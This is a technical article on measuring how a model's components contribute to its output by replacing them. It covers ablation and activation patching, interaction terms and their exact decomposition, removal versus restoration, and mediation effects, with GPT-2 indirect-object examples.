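# Attributing a Model's Output to Its Components by Replacement: Single Effects, Interaction Terms and Exact Accounting

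## Components, reference versions and edited models

Component replacement measures how much one part of a computing system contributes to the system's output. A researcher runs the system on an input, replaces one part with a different function, runs the system again on the same input and compares the two outputs. Researchers use the method mainly in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which internal parts of a trained neural network produce a given behaviour. Engineers also use it on systems built from separate modules, to find the module that is reducing performance. Versions of the method include ablation, activation patching, causal tracing and interchange intervention, and much of the difference between them is in what the researcher substitutes for the original part.

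Neural networks suit the method because they are compositions of functions, each of which takes numbers from earlier functions and passes numbers on. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, treat a trained model as a graph in which every node with trained parameters is a component. A component map is the function that a component computes from its input to its output. The researcher chooses how finely to divide the model, and this choice greatly affects the number of components. Shah and colleagues divided a small image classifier into 2,306 convolutional filters and a larger one, a vision transformer, into 82,944 rows of weight matrices. For a coarser analysis, a researcher could instead treat the transformer's 12 blocks as the components.

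### The transformer as a running sum

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention component, which moves information between token positions, followed by an MLP, a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately.

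Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this arrangement in a form that much later work has adopted. Each position has a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it, so at any depth the stream is simply the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. For a stream z, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, write the two updates in one layer as

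z′ = z + Attn(Norm(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(Norm(z′))

where Norm rescales the vector before the layer works on it.

An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, and its output is the sum of theirs. Each head computes a value vector from the stream at each position, then mixes those vectors across positions according to its attention pattern, a table of weights that sets how much each position draws on the others. It multiplies the mixture by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream. The head computes both the pattern and the values from the stream, so its output depends on what earlier layers have added.

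At the end, the model converts the final stream into a score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token, and the logits determine the probabilities of the next token. Studies of language models often use the logit difference as the output, which is the logit of one chosen token minus the logit of another. The best-known test case is indirect object identification (IOI), with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". Here the output is the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary". A difference of 3 means "John" is about 20 times as probable as "Mary", and anything that raises both logits equally cancels out.

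Because the stream is a sum, we can calculate how much the vector added by one head contributes directly to the logit difference, if we ignore normalisation. The same vector also changes the input to every later layer, and for some heads this indirect effect is larger than the direct one. Replacement measures the two effects together.

### Edited sets and drops

Let Y be the measured output. The researcher chooses a set S of components, the edited set, gives each component in S a reference map in place of its own, leaves every other component alone and runs the model again. Write Y(S) for the result. The drop is

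D(S) = Y(∅) − Y(S)

where Y(∅) is the output of the original model, so the drop of the empty set is 0. The drop for one component alone, D({i}), is that component's single effect. Shah and colleagues know the same comparison as leave-one-out.

A positive drop means the output fell. When the output is a loss, where lower is better, damage appears as a negative drop, and some authors reverse the subtraction to keep harm positive. With n components, there are 2ⁿ possible edited sets. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that is still a standard test subject, has 144 heads, so it has about 2 × 10⁴³ edited sets. This is one reason researchers usually report single effects.

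### Replacing a function and fixing a value

Suppose the residual stream is a single number that starts at 1. Component *a* doubles its input and adds the result, 2, to the stream, which becomes 3. Component *b* squares its input and adds the result, 9, to the stream, so the final output is 12.

If we replace *a* with the zero map, the stream stays at 1, *b* squares 1 instead of 3, and the output drops by 10 to 2. Of that drop, only 2 is the amount *a* itself added. The other 8 comes from *b*, which is unedited but recomputes on a changed input.

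Now suppose *a* is restored and *b* is edited instead. One researcher gives *b* a reference map that returns its input unchanged, so *b* receives 3 and returns 3, and the output is 6. Another researcher fixes *b*'s output at the constant 3, and the output is again 6, so *b* has the same single effect under both edits. With this one input, no experiment on *b* alone can tell the edits apart. They give different outputs when *a* is also replaced by the zero map. The stream reaching *b* is then 1, so the reference map returns 1 and the output is 2, a joint drop of 10. The constant is still 3, so the output is 4, a joint drop of 8.

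A component's output can change because its map changed or because its input did. Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing (2022), in *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes*, separate the same two causes for prediction models, where a person's credit score may rise because the lender upgraded the scoring model or because the person became richer. Research on causality calls the two kinds of edit hard and soft interventions. As Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) define them in *Causal Abstraction*, a hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant function, and a soft intervention replaces it with another function of the model's variables. A constant is also a function, so fixing a value is a special case of replacing a map. But *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (2022) points out that hard interventions cannot represent every mechanistic change to a real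 system.

Activation patching is a hard intervention. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the output of a component, such as an MLP layer. The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt, replaces that component's output with the saved one, and measures how the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" change. During the second run, the component has a constant map because it outputs the saved Louvre vector whatever its input. The layers after it recompute as usual.

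In trained models, copying a component's weights can identify different components as important than copying its output does. Sun and colleagues took a base language model and its instruction-tuned version, kept the prompt fixed, and edited the base model one head or neuron at a time. They either copied in the component's weights from the tuned model, so that it applied the tuned function to the base model's stream, or copied in the output it had produced inside the tuned model. They scored each edit by how far an internal state that carries the instruction moved towards its tuned value. On a task that requires answers in capital letters, the highest-scoring components were mostly middle-layer heads when outputs were copied and mostly early-layer neurons when weights were copied, with limited overlap between the two rankings. This is probably because an output recorded inside the tuned model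 already includes the effects of earlier tuned layers, whereas copied weights transfer only the component's own change.

### What goes into the vacated place

A drop is always measured relative to a replacement, and its size can vary a good deal with the replacement used. These are the replacements in common use.

| Replacement | What stands in for the component | What the drop measures |
|---|---|---|
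| Zero | An output of zeros | The effect of the component adding nothing |
| Average | Its mean output over a set of prompts | What its response to this particular prompt adds |
| Value from another prompt | Its output on a second, usually similar prompt | How far the output depends, through this component, on what differs between the prompts |
| Fitted constant | The constant that leaves the model with the lowest loss | The least that losing the component's information can cost |
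| Another model's component | The same part of a sibling model, for example before fine-tuning | What training changed in that part |
| Written program | Code that a person can read | What the program misses about the component |
| True map | A rule known to be correct | What the component's errors cost |

Zero is probably the hardest reference value to interpret, though it looks like the natural choice. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) repeats an older complaint that the zero point is arbitrary, because nothing in training makes a vector of zeros mean "no information". Shah and colleagues use zeros themselves but warn that ablation is not removal, since it systematically shifts later activations away from their usual range. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, recommends zeros only when no contrasting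 pair of prompts is available.

Replacing a component's output with an average, or with its value from another prompt, keeps the model closer to its normal state than setting the output to zero. Both methods remove what varies across the chosen prompts and preserve what stays constant, which helps a researcher isolate, for example, the choice of name in an IOI prompt while leaving general grammar alone. But the two methods are not interchangeable. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that the first inserts an average activation, while the second, repeated over many prompts, averages the effects of different activations. The results differ where later layers are nonlinear, for the same reason that the square of an average is not the average of the squares.

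Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, ask how well the model could have done without a given component. They note that replacing a component deletes information about the input, which is the effect to be measured, but can also "spoof" the later layers by inserting information that belongs to a different input or conflicts with what the other components supply. To limit spoofing, they use gradient descent to find the constant a* that minimises the edited model's expected loss against the original model's predictions. No replacement that ignores the input can do better, because the expected loss of a random replacement is the average of the losses of the constants it draws, which cannot be lower than the loss of the best constant. Any extra loss from replacing the component with zeros or an average must therefore come from spoofing. Li and Janson concede that the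 fitted constant may still spoof a little, because every value the component could take may convey something.

The remaining replacements in the table are true functions. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) runs the late layers of a fine-tuned model on the early state of its base model, and the late layers recompute everything from that state. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) uses Python programs that produce a head's attention pattern from the input text. This replacement is a hybrid. The program does not take the residual stream as input, so edits to earlier layers cannot alter the pattern, but the values that the head moves still come from the edited stream.

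### What a component adds and what its errors cost

The arithmetic is the same for a true map as for any other replacement, but the result means something different. With zeros or an average, the drop measures how much the component adds over a less informative replacement. A true map is more informative than the component, so if the output is a quality score, the drop will usually be negative, and its size measures how much the component's mistakes lowered the score. These two quantities can differ greatly. For example, a rain forecaster who is right nine days in ten is much better than a fixed guess but only slightly worse than a perfect forecast.

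A component's true map is available only when someone knows its correct function, which nobody does for a head in GPT-2. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) therefore uses a simulated market, where the simulator records which of three hidden regimes (bull, stagnation or crisis) the market is in. The agent has a detector that infers the regime, a generator that draws scenarios of future returns for that regime, and an optimiser that picks a portfolio.

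Alzahrani gave the generator the recorded regime in place of the detector's estimate. Over 16 paired runs, the Sharpe ratio (mean return divided by volatility) changed by +0.041 ± 0.153, which is no detectable gain. The detector was nonetheless poor, identifying only 7% of crises in the markets with the most extreme returns. The generator's own weakness may explain this. Even with the true regime as its input, it reproduced only 29% of the real gap in mean returns between bull markets and crises, so a better detector was unlikely to produce a detectable gain. Alzahrani records a null result of this kind as unresolved. Replacing a component locates a bottleneck if the output improves, but if it doesn't, a later component may simply be masking the repair.

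### When the drops do not add up

A component's effect can therefore depend on the state of the others, so the simplest use of single effects, adding them, can give the wrong total. With the two reference maps in the toy stream above, the separate drops were 10 and 6, which sum to 16, but the joint drop was 10.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found the same thing in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. The model's heads can be treated as two large components, the 26 heads that earlier research identified as the circuit for this task and the other 118. Each head's output is replaced with its output on a second prompt in which no name repeats. Replacing the circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75 on average, and replacing the other heads lowers it by 1.44, for a sum of 6.19. Replacing all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68, which is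 less than replacing the circuit alone does. The same was true on 860 of the 1,000 individual pairs.

The missing 2.5 logits are an interaction between the two groups of heads. The interaction is negative because replacing both groups together lowers the logit difference by less than the sum of the drops from replacing each separately. An inclusion-exclusion sum over the edited sets accounts for it exactly. While the circuit is intact, the other 118 heads push the output towards the right name, and replacing them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Replacing them after the circuit has been replaced raises the logit difference by 1.08, because they then push towards the wrong name.

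## The exact decomposition over subsets of edited components

For the two groups of heads in GPT-2 small, one correction accounted for the difference between the sum of the separate drops and the joint drop. Three components require four corrections, one for each pair and one for the triple, and ten components require 1,013. To avoid counting any effect twice, each correction must cover only the part of its set's joint effect that the smaller sets within it leave unexplained.

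### Interaction terms

For a nonempty set T of components, the interaction term is

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T|−|R|) D(R), summed over all subsets R of T

where |T| is the number of components in T, also called the order of the term. A drop enters with a plus sign if R lacks an even number of T's components (T itself lacks none) and with a minus sign if R lacks an odd number. Written out for one, two and three components, with D(ab) short for D({a, b}), this gives

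I(a) = D(a)

I(ab) = D(ab) − D(a) − D(b)

I(abc) = D(abc) + D(a) + D(b) + D(c) − D(ab) − D(ac) − D(bc)

The last line adds the single effects back because subtracting the three pair drops removes each one twice.

A small system shows the terms at work. Components A, B and C all receive the same input x and pass it on unchanged, and the reference map for each returns 0 whatever the input. The output is

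y = max(A, B) + A × C

With x = 1, the original output is 1 + 1 = 2. There are eight edited sets.

| Edited set | Output | Drop | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 0 | |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B | 0 | 2 | +1 |
| A, C | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| B, C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The seven terms sum to 2, the joint drop for all three components. The single effects also sum to 2, but only because the interaction terms +1 and −1 cancel. For A and B, the single effects sum to 1 and the joint drop is 2. For A and C, the single effects sum to 2 and the joint drop is 1.

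A pair term is the change in either component's effect once the other has been replaced, as Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out. Replacing B has no effect while A is in place, because the maximum is 1 either way. Once A has been replaced, replacing B lowers the output by 1, so I(AB) is +1 and B is a backup for A. C's effect falls from 1 to 0 when A is replaced, because the product is then already 0. I(AC) is therefore −1, which indicates serial dependence, where neither component contributes without the other.

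These interpretations of the sign are reliable only for pairs of components that help the output. Suppose the output is 2 − A × C, so A and C together lower it. Replacing either one, or both, raises the output by 1. All three drops are −1, and the pair term is −1 + 1 + 1 = +1, although A and C depend on each other exactly as before. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found positive terms of this kind in GPT-2 small, between heads that push towards the wrong name and the heads whose signal they rely on.

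At order 3, the sign alone is even less informative. If the output is A × B × C, a chain of three components, every nonempty edited set has a drop of 1, and the terms are +1 for each component, −1 for each pair and +1 for the triple. If the output is max(A, B, C), so that the three components back each other up, only replacing all three has any effect, and the triple term is again +1 while all the others are 0. Only the lower-order terms distinguish the two cases.

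### Why the terms always add up

The identity is that, for every edited set S,

D(S) = Σ I(T), summed over all nonempty subsets T of S

To prove the decomposition, we substitute the definition of each I(T) into the right-hand side. This gives a signed sum of drops, and we only need to count how often each drop occurs. The drop D(R) occurs once for every set T that contains R and lies inside S, with the sign (−1)^(|T|−|R|).

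If R is S itself, the only such T is S, so D(S) occurs once, with a plus sign. If R is smaller, pick any component c that is in S but not in R. The sets T now fall into pairs, each made up of a set without c and the same set with c added. The two sizes differ by one, so the two signs are opposite and the two copies of D(R) cancel. Every drop except D(S) disappears in this way. (The empty set is missing from the sum over T, but this makes no difference because D(∅) is 0.)

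Vaidvanathan and colleagues get the same cancellation by counting. If R lacks k of the components in S, the number of sets T that contain exactly j of those k is the binomial coefficient C(k, j), and the signs add up to

Σ C(k, j) (−1)^j = (1 − 1)^k = 0, for j from 0 to k

In the example, D(C) = 1 occurs with a plus sign in I(C) and I(ABC) and with a minus sign in I(AC) and I(BC).

These are the only terms that satisfy the identity for every S. For a single component, the identity gives I(a) = D(a). For a pair, it gives I(ab) = D(ab) − D(a) − D(b), and the terms for larger sets are determined in the same way. Single effects therefore add up to D(S) for every edited set S if and only if every term of order 2 or more is 0.

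The terms are also linear in the drops, so if the output is a sum of two parts, its terms are the sums of the terms for each part. In the example, the maximum contributes only the +1 for A and B together, while the product contributes 1 for A, 1 for C and −1 for A and C together. *Möbius transforms and Shapley values for vector-valued functions* (Forré and Jansma, 2025) proves the inversion for vector-valued functions, so the same sums apply to a model's whole list of logits.

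### Möbius inversion and Harsanyi's dividends

This identity is a case of Möbius inversion. In 1832 August Möbius found a way to recover a function on the whole numbers from its sums over divisors. Rota (1964), in *On the Foundations of Combinatorial Theory I. Theory of Möbius Functions*, developed the theory for partially ordered sets, where some elements may not be comparable, and credited the general formula to Weisner, Hall and Ward. Subsets ordered by inclusion form one such set, and for them the formula reduces to inclusion-exclusion, with the alternating signs used above. Rota compares the inversion to the fundamental theorem of calculus. On this analogy, adding interaction terms to get a drop is like integrating, and taking the alternating sum of drops to get a term is like differentiating.

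The same quantities entered economics as dividends. Harsanyi (1963), in *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game*, used them in a theory of how members of a group divide what they earn together. In *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, Dehez (2015) traces the idea to a 1959 paper by Harsanyi. A cooperative game assigns a worth to every coalition of players, the amount the coalition can secure without the others. Each coalition also has a dividend to share among its members, equal to its worth minus the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside it. If the players are components, the coalitions are edited sets and the worth is the drop, then the dividend is I(T).

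The correspondence is exact, but economists usually add an assumption that does not hold for neural networks. Dehez assumes that games are superadditive, meaning that two separate coalitions never lose by joining. In the example, A and C each have a drop of 1, so superadditivity would require a joint drop of at least 2, but their joint drop is only 1. Dehez also notes that if no dividend is negative, a coalition is never worth less than a smaller one inside it. In GPT-2 small, replacing all the heads causes a smaller drop than replacing only those in the circuit, so some of their interaction terms must be negative.

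### Replacing components one after another

A researcher can also get an exact total without computing any interaction terms. Replace the components one at a time, leave each replacement in place, and credit each component with the further drop it causes. With the order A, B, C, the credits are

D(A) + [D(AB) − D(A)] + [D(ABC) − D(AB)] = 1 + 1 + 0 = 2

Each intermediate drop is added once and subtracted once, so only the joint drop remains. This holds whatever order the components are edited in, but their credits depend on the order.

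| Order of replacement | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every row sums to 2, but A can receive the entire drop or none of it, because each interaction term goes in full to whichever of its components the researcher replaces last. In the order B, A, C, component A gets its single effect of 1 plus the +1 it shares with B, while C gets its single effect of 1 plus the −1 it shares with A. In the order C, A, B, the −1 goes to A and cancels its single effect, and the +1 goes to B.

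An ablation table that removes a system's parts cumulatively therefore shows the credits for one of n! possible orders, though some orders may give the same credits, as here. Because its rows add up, readers may place more confidence in the individual figures than is warranted. Averaging the credits over all orders removes the dependence on order and gives the Shapley value, one of several rules for dividing interaction terms among components.

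### Effects after other components have gone

A researcher often knows one set of components that matters and wants to find which others take over when that set fails. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves two propositions about this problem.

Let P be the known set and u a component outside it. In the intact model, u's effect is D(u). Once P has gone, its effect is D(P ∪ {u}) − D(P). Apply the identity to each of these two drops. Every term that leaves out u occurs in both sums and cancels in the subtraction, so what remains is every term that includes u:

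D(P ∪ {u}) − D(P) = Σ I(R ∪ {u}), summed over all subsets R of P

The term for empty R is I(u), u's effect in the intact model. Subtracting it from both sides gives the proposition that the growth in u's effect after removing P equals the sum of all interaction terms, of every order, that link u to members of P.

In the example, B's effect grows from 0 to 1 once A is replaced, which matches I(AB) = +1. A growth of 0 does not show that a component is independent of the known set, because its interactions with the set can cancel. If the known set is B and C, A's effect is 1 before they are replaced and D(ABC) − D(BC) = 1 afterwards, so the growth is 0. But A interacts with both B and C. The growth is the sum I(AB) + I(AC) + I(ABC) = 1 − 1 + 0, in which the backup term I(AB) and the serial term I(AC) cancel.

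Computing the growth takes four outputs, however many components P contains: those of the intact model, the model without u, the model without P, and the model without either. The first and third are the same for every candidate u, so Gong and colleagues can test m candidates with 2m + 2 runs over their prompts. With the 26 circuit heads of GPT-2 small as P and the other 118 heads as candidates, that is 238 runs. Computing the separate terms behind each sum would take 2^26 × 119 runs, or about 8 billion.

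To rank candidates, Gong and colleagues use the growth in the size of an effect, whatever its direction. They take the change in every logit, compute its variance with the original next-token probabilities as weights, and average over prompts and positions. A shift that is equal for all logits counts as no effect, since it leaves the probabilities alone. For a single-number output, the corresponding score would be a difference of squares. If u's effect starts at d and grows by g, the score is

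(d + g)² − d² = 2dg + g²

After A is removed, component B scores 0 + 1 = 1, and component C, whose effect shrinks from 1 to 0, scores −2 + 1 = −1. The score suits a search for dormant backups, for which d is 0 and only g² is left. The search would miss a component whose effect changes from −1 to +1, because its score is 2 × (−1) × 2 + 4 = 0.

The other proposition concerns scores that do not require P to be removed. Gong and colleagues call a score intact-state if it depends only on facts about one component in the unedited model: its activation, the derivative of the output with respect to that activation, and its single effect. Common gradient-based rankings are intact-state. The proposition states that such scores cannot always distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing.

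The proof is a construction. Let q be 1 while P is in place and 0 once it has gone. Let b and n be the activations of two other components, each equal to 1 in the intact model and 0 after ablation. Suppose the model adds to its logits a fixed vector w multiplied by

q + (1 − q) b

and ignores n altogether. With P in place, q is 1 and the multiplier is 1 whatever b is. Ablating b changes nothing, and the derivative with respect to b is (1 − q)w = 0. The same is true of n, and both activations are 1, so every intact-state score gives the two components equal marks. Now remove P. The multiplier becomes b, which is 1, so the output doesn't move at all and b has made good the entire loss. If b goes as well, the model loses w. If n goes instead, nothing happens.

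When q and b are each 0 or 1, the multiplier equals max(q, b), so this is a smoother version of the pair A and B from the example. The smoothing matters because max(A, B) has a corner at A = B = 1, where its derivative is undefined.

It is less clear how much this limits practice. The proposition proves that such pairs can exist, but not that they are common. Backups in trained models may keep some effect while the main components are working, and on GPT-2 small Gong and colleagues found that intact-state scores ranked known backups somewhat better than chance. The result also covers only information about one component at a time. In the construction, the mixed second derivative with respect to q and b is −w, so a researcher who changed both slightly in an otherwise intact model could tell b from n.

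### Exactness and mechanism

The terms sum to the joint drop whatever values the drops take. If a researcher replaced the seven drops in the example with random numbers, the terms computed from them would still add up. They would also add up if a bug had replaced the wrong head in half the runs. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) states the principle as an equivalence between any two functions on the subsets of a finite set, with no condition on where the numbers come from. With n components there are 2ⁿ − 1 drops and 2ⁿ − 1 terms, so the terms restate the measurements.

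Gevaert and Saeys prove that for any exact split of a function into one piece per subset of its input features, some rule for removing features produces that split. So exactness is no reason to prefer one removal rule over another.

Different mechanisms can also produce the same table of drops. Consider a program that outputs 1 + C if A is 1 and outputs B otherwise. Its eight outputs are the same as those of max(A, B) + A × C, so all seven interaction terms agree too, even though the program uses A to switch between two formulas and never takes a maximum or multiplies. A reference map that halves A's output would distinguish the two systems. With B and C still at 1, the original gives max(½, 1) + ½ = 1.5 and the switch gives 1. "Backup" and "serial dependence" describe how the output responds to particular edits, and several circuits may fit each description.

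Interaction terms also depend on the scale used to measure the output. Suppose the output is A × C and the reference maps halve each component's value. The drops are ½ for A, ½ for C and ¾ for both, so the pair term is −¼. If the researcher records the logarithm instead, the drops are log 2, log 2 and 2 log 2, and the pair term is 0. The same runs show an interaction on one scale and none on the other, so comparing a study that measures probabilities with one that measures logits requires care.

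The decomposition can test the hypothesis that a system has no interactions above order 2. If the hypothesis is true, the single and pair terms predict the drop for any larger set before anyone measures it. In the example, they predict 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 − 1 + 0 = 2 for all three components, which is correct. For max(A, B, C), every single and pair drop is 0, so the predicted drop for all three is 0, but the measured drop is 1, which shows that the hypothesis is false for that system.

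### The number of runs and the growth of error

Computing every term for n components takes 2ⁿ runs per input. Gong and colleagues ablated each of the 144 heads of GPT-2 small in turn, over 48 prompts, in 2.9 seconds on one graphics processor, or about 0.02 seconds per edited set. At that rate, running every subset of 12 heads would take under a minute and a half, every subset of 20 about six hours, and every subset of 30 about eight months. Running every subset of all 144 heads would take about 10³⁴ years.

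Computing only the low-order terms takes much less time. In GPT-2 small, evaluating all 10,296 pairs of heads takes about three and a half minutes, and evaluating all 487,344 triples takes under three hours. But larger models have more heads and slower runs, and the higher-order terms are not guaranteed to be small. Vaidvanathan and colleagues judge exact methods intractable for the models researchers now care about.

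Grouping components is another way to save runs. If G and H are two groups with no members in common, then

D(G ∪ H) − D(G) − D(H) = Σ I(T), summed over all T in G ∪ H with members in both groups

because the terms inside G and the terms inside H cancel. The interaction of −2.5 logits between the circuit and the other heads of GPT-2 small is a sum of this kind. It takes four runs per prompt pair and combines about 2 × 10⁴³ separate terms, of every order from 2 to 144. It gives the net interaction between the groups but cannot show which heads produce it.

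Measurement error adds a further limit. Written in outputs instead of drops, a term of order k is

I(T) = −Σ (−1)^(k−|R|) Y(R), summed over all subsets R of T

This sum contains 2^k outputs, each once, with a plus or a minus sign. Suppose each measured output carries an independent error with standard deviation s. The variances of independent errors add regardless of the signs, so the term has variance 2^k × s² and standard deviation s × 2^(k/2). The standard deviation is 2s for a pair, 8s at order 6 and 32s at order 10. To reduce it to s, a researcher would have to average 2^k repeats of each of the 2^k runs, which at order 10 means about a million runs for one term.

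The joint drop, by contrast, is the difference of two outputs, so its error is about 1.4s for an edited set of any size. The errors in the separate terms cancel when added, so an account can sum exactly to a well-measured total even when most of its high-order terms are noise.

The formula assumes independent errors, which is realistic when each run uses fresh random events, as in a simulated market, or a fresh sample of prompts. A network that runs without random sampling always gives the same output for the same prompt and edit. The uncertainty then comes from the choice of prompts, and much of it cancels if every edited set uses the same prompts. Vaidvanathan and colleagues used the same 1,000 prompt pairs throughout. In their results, the three drops that make up the interaction between the two groups of heads have 95% margins of ±0.15, ±0.14 and ±0.08. Independent errors of that size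 would give the interaction a margin of ±0.22, but its actual margin is ±0.08.

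## How the result depends on the reference and on the direction of replacement

Every drop so far was measured by removal, which starts from the intact model and replaces components. A researcher can also start with every component replaced and put original components back, which is called restoration. Restoration uses the same 2ⁿ outputs as removal, but it often gives a component a different score.

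### Removing components and restoring them

Let N be the set of all components, so that Y(N) is the output of the fully replaced model. If the researcher restores the components in T, the edited set shrinks to N∖T, the components of N that are not in T. The gain from restoring T is

G(T) = Y(N∖T) − Y(N) = D(N) − D(N∖T)

For one component, this gain is the further drop caused by replacing it after all the others, whereas its single effect is the drop caused by replacing it first.

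Gains have interaction terms of their own, with the same alternating signs as before:

J(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T|−|R|) G(R), summed over all subsets R of T

The removal terms determine these restoration terms. D(N) is the sum of every I(U), and D(N∖R) is the sum of those whose sets U share no component with R. So G(R) is the sum of I(U) over the sets U that share at least one component with R. Substitute this into J(T) and count how often each I(U) occurs. If T has a component c outside U, the copies cancel in pairs as in the earlier proof, because adding c to R does not change whether R overlaps U. If U contains the whole of T, every nonempty R overlaps U. The signs over all subsets of T add up to 0, so without the empty set they add up to (−1)^(|T|+1). Therefore, for any nonempty T,

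J(T) = (−1)^(|T|+1) Σ I(U), summed over all sets U that contain T

A single component's gain is thus its single effect plus every interaction term that includes it. For the earlier system, max(A, B) + A × C, with all inputs at 1 and a reference of all zeros, the two directions compare as follows.

| Set | Removal term I | Gain from restoring | Restoration term J |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
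| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | +1 | 1 | −1 |
| A, C | −1 | 2 | +1 |
| B, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Both columns of terms sum to 2, but removal gives A, B and C scores of 1, 0 and 1, while restoration gives them 1, 1 and 0. B is A's backup, so removing it doesn't change the output, but restoring it to a model without A raises the output by 1. C works only when A is present, so removing it lowers the output by 1, but restoring it without A changes nothing. Removal therefore tends to miss backups, and restoration tends to miss components that work only in combination with others.

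For the three-component chain A × B × C, all seven removal terms are nonzero, but restoring any one or two components has no effect, so only the triple has a nonzero restoration term. For max(A, B, C), the removal and restoration results are swapped. A researcher who finds no single effects in one direction may therefore find them in the other.

### Four runs on two prompts

Activation patching takes its reference values from a second prompt, so the natural choice for a fully replaced model is the model running on that prompt. Let a be the original prompt, a′ the second one, and M(a) the output of component M on a. Then Y(a, M(a′)) is the model's output when it runs on a with M's output fixed at M(a′). Researchers call this removal experiment noising. In denoising, they run the model on a′ and fix M's output at M(a).

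Each run combines one value of M with one state of its bypass, which is everything that reaches the later layers without passing through M. For an attention head, the bypass is the incoming residual stream plus the outputs of the other heads in the layer. For an MLP, it is the residual stream that the MLP adds its output to.

Suppose the stream has two coordinates. M writes the first, the bypass supplies the second, and the later layers multiply them. On prompt a the coordinates are 3 and 5, and on a′ they are 1 and 2. The four possible outputs are Y(a) = 15, Y(a, M(a′)) = 5, Y(a′, M(a)) = 6 and Y(a′) = 2. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use the outputs of such runs to define five quantities.

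| Quantity | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect (TE) | Y(a) − Y(a′) | 13 |
| Natural indirect effect (NIE), from noising | Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) | 10 |
| Pure indirect effect (PIE), from denoising | Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′) | 4 |
| Pure direct effect (PDE) | Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′) | 3 |
| Mediated interaction (INT) | Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′) | 6 |

Cancelling outputs gives two identities:

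NIE = PIE + INT

TE = PIE + PDE + INT

NIE and PIE both measure M's effect, but the bypass carries information from a in NIE and from a′ in PIE. INT is the difference between the two effects. Noising, the usual way to rank a transformer's components, adds all of INT to the component's score. Choosing between NIE and PIE can change the ranking a good deal. For example, one head in GPT-2 small ranks first by PIE and twelfth by NIE.

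Swapping the two prompts turns noising into the original denoising experiment, with the sign of the effect reversed. In the example, NIE changes from 10 to −4 and PIE from 4 to −10, while INT stays at 6. The direction of patching is therefore determined by which prompt supplies the bypass.

The sign of INT is easy to misread because it is the opposite of the sign of the pair term I. If M and its bypass are treated as two components, INT is their restoration term J, and J = −I when there are only two components. Replacing M lowers the output by 10, replacing the bypass lowers it by 9 and replacing both lowers it by 13, so I is 13 − 10 − 9 = −6 and INT is +6. When both components help the output, a positive INT means that they depend on each other, and a positive I means that they back each other up. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use both conventions in one paper, where INT has the sign of J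 and the "cross-interaction" between two patched components has the sign of I.

Denoising also restores a component's output value, not its map. In a run on a′, M's map is already in place and computes M(a′), so restoring the map would change nothing. The researcher has to fix M's output at M(a), which M would never compute from the stream it now receives. The drop of 9 for the bypass therefore applies only if M stays at its old output.

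### Origins in epidemiology

These quantities come from medical research, where the component is an intermediate variable between an exposure and a disease. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that, without special assumptions, even a randomised crossover trial of the exposure cannot separate its direct effect from its effect through the intermediate variable. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, credit that paper with introducing the pure direct effect, the effect a treatment would have had if its influence on the intermediate variable had been blocked.

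*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl 2013, first presented in 2001) defines both effects in a way that also works for nonlinear systems. In one of its examples, a drug causes headaches, so patients on the drug take more aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. To find the indirect effect, one withholds the drug but gives each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken while on it. This is Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′), so Pearl's natural indirect effect is PIE in the table above. Vaidvanathan and colleagues instead measure the indirect effect with the treatment present. *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect* (VanderWeele 2013) showed that what researchers often take as an indirect effect splits further into a pure indirect effect and a mediated interaction. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* expresses the mediated interaction using the same four outputs as INT.

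Pearl also describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The drug alone has no effect, so PDE is 0, and if aspirin alone also does nothing for the disease, PIE is 0 too. The patient's whole recovery under treatment is then INT, and splitting it into direct and indirect parts would be arbitrary.

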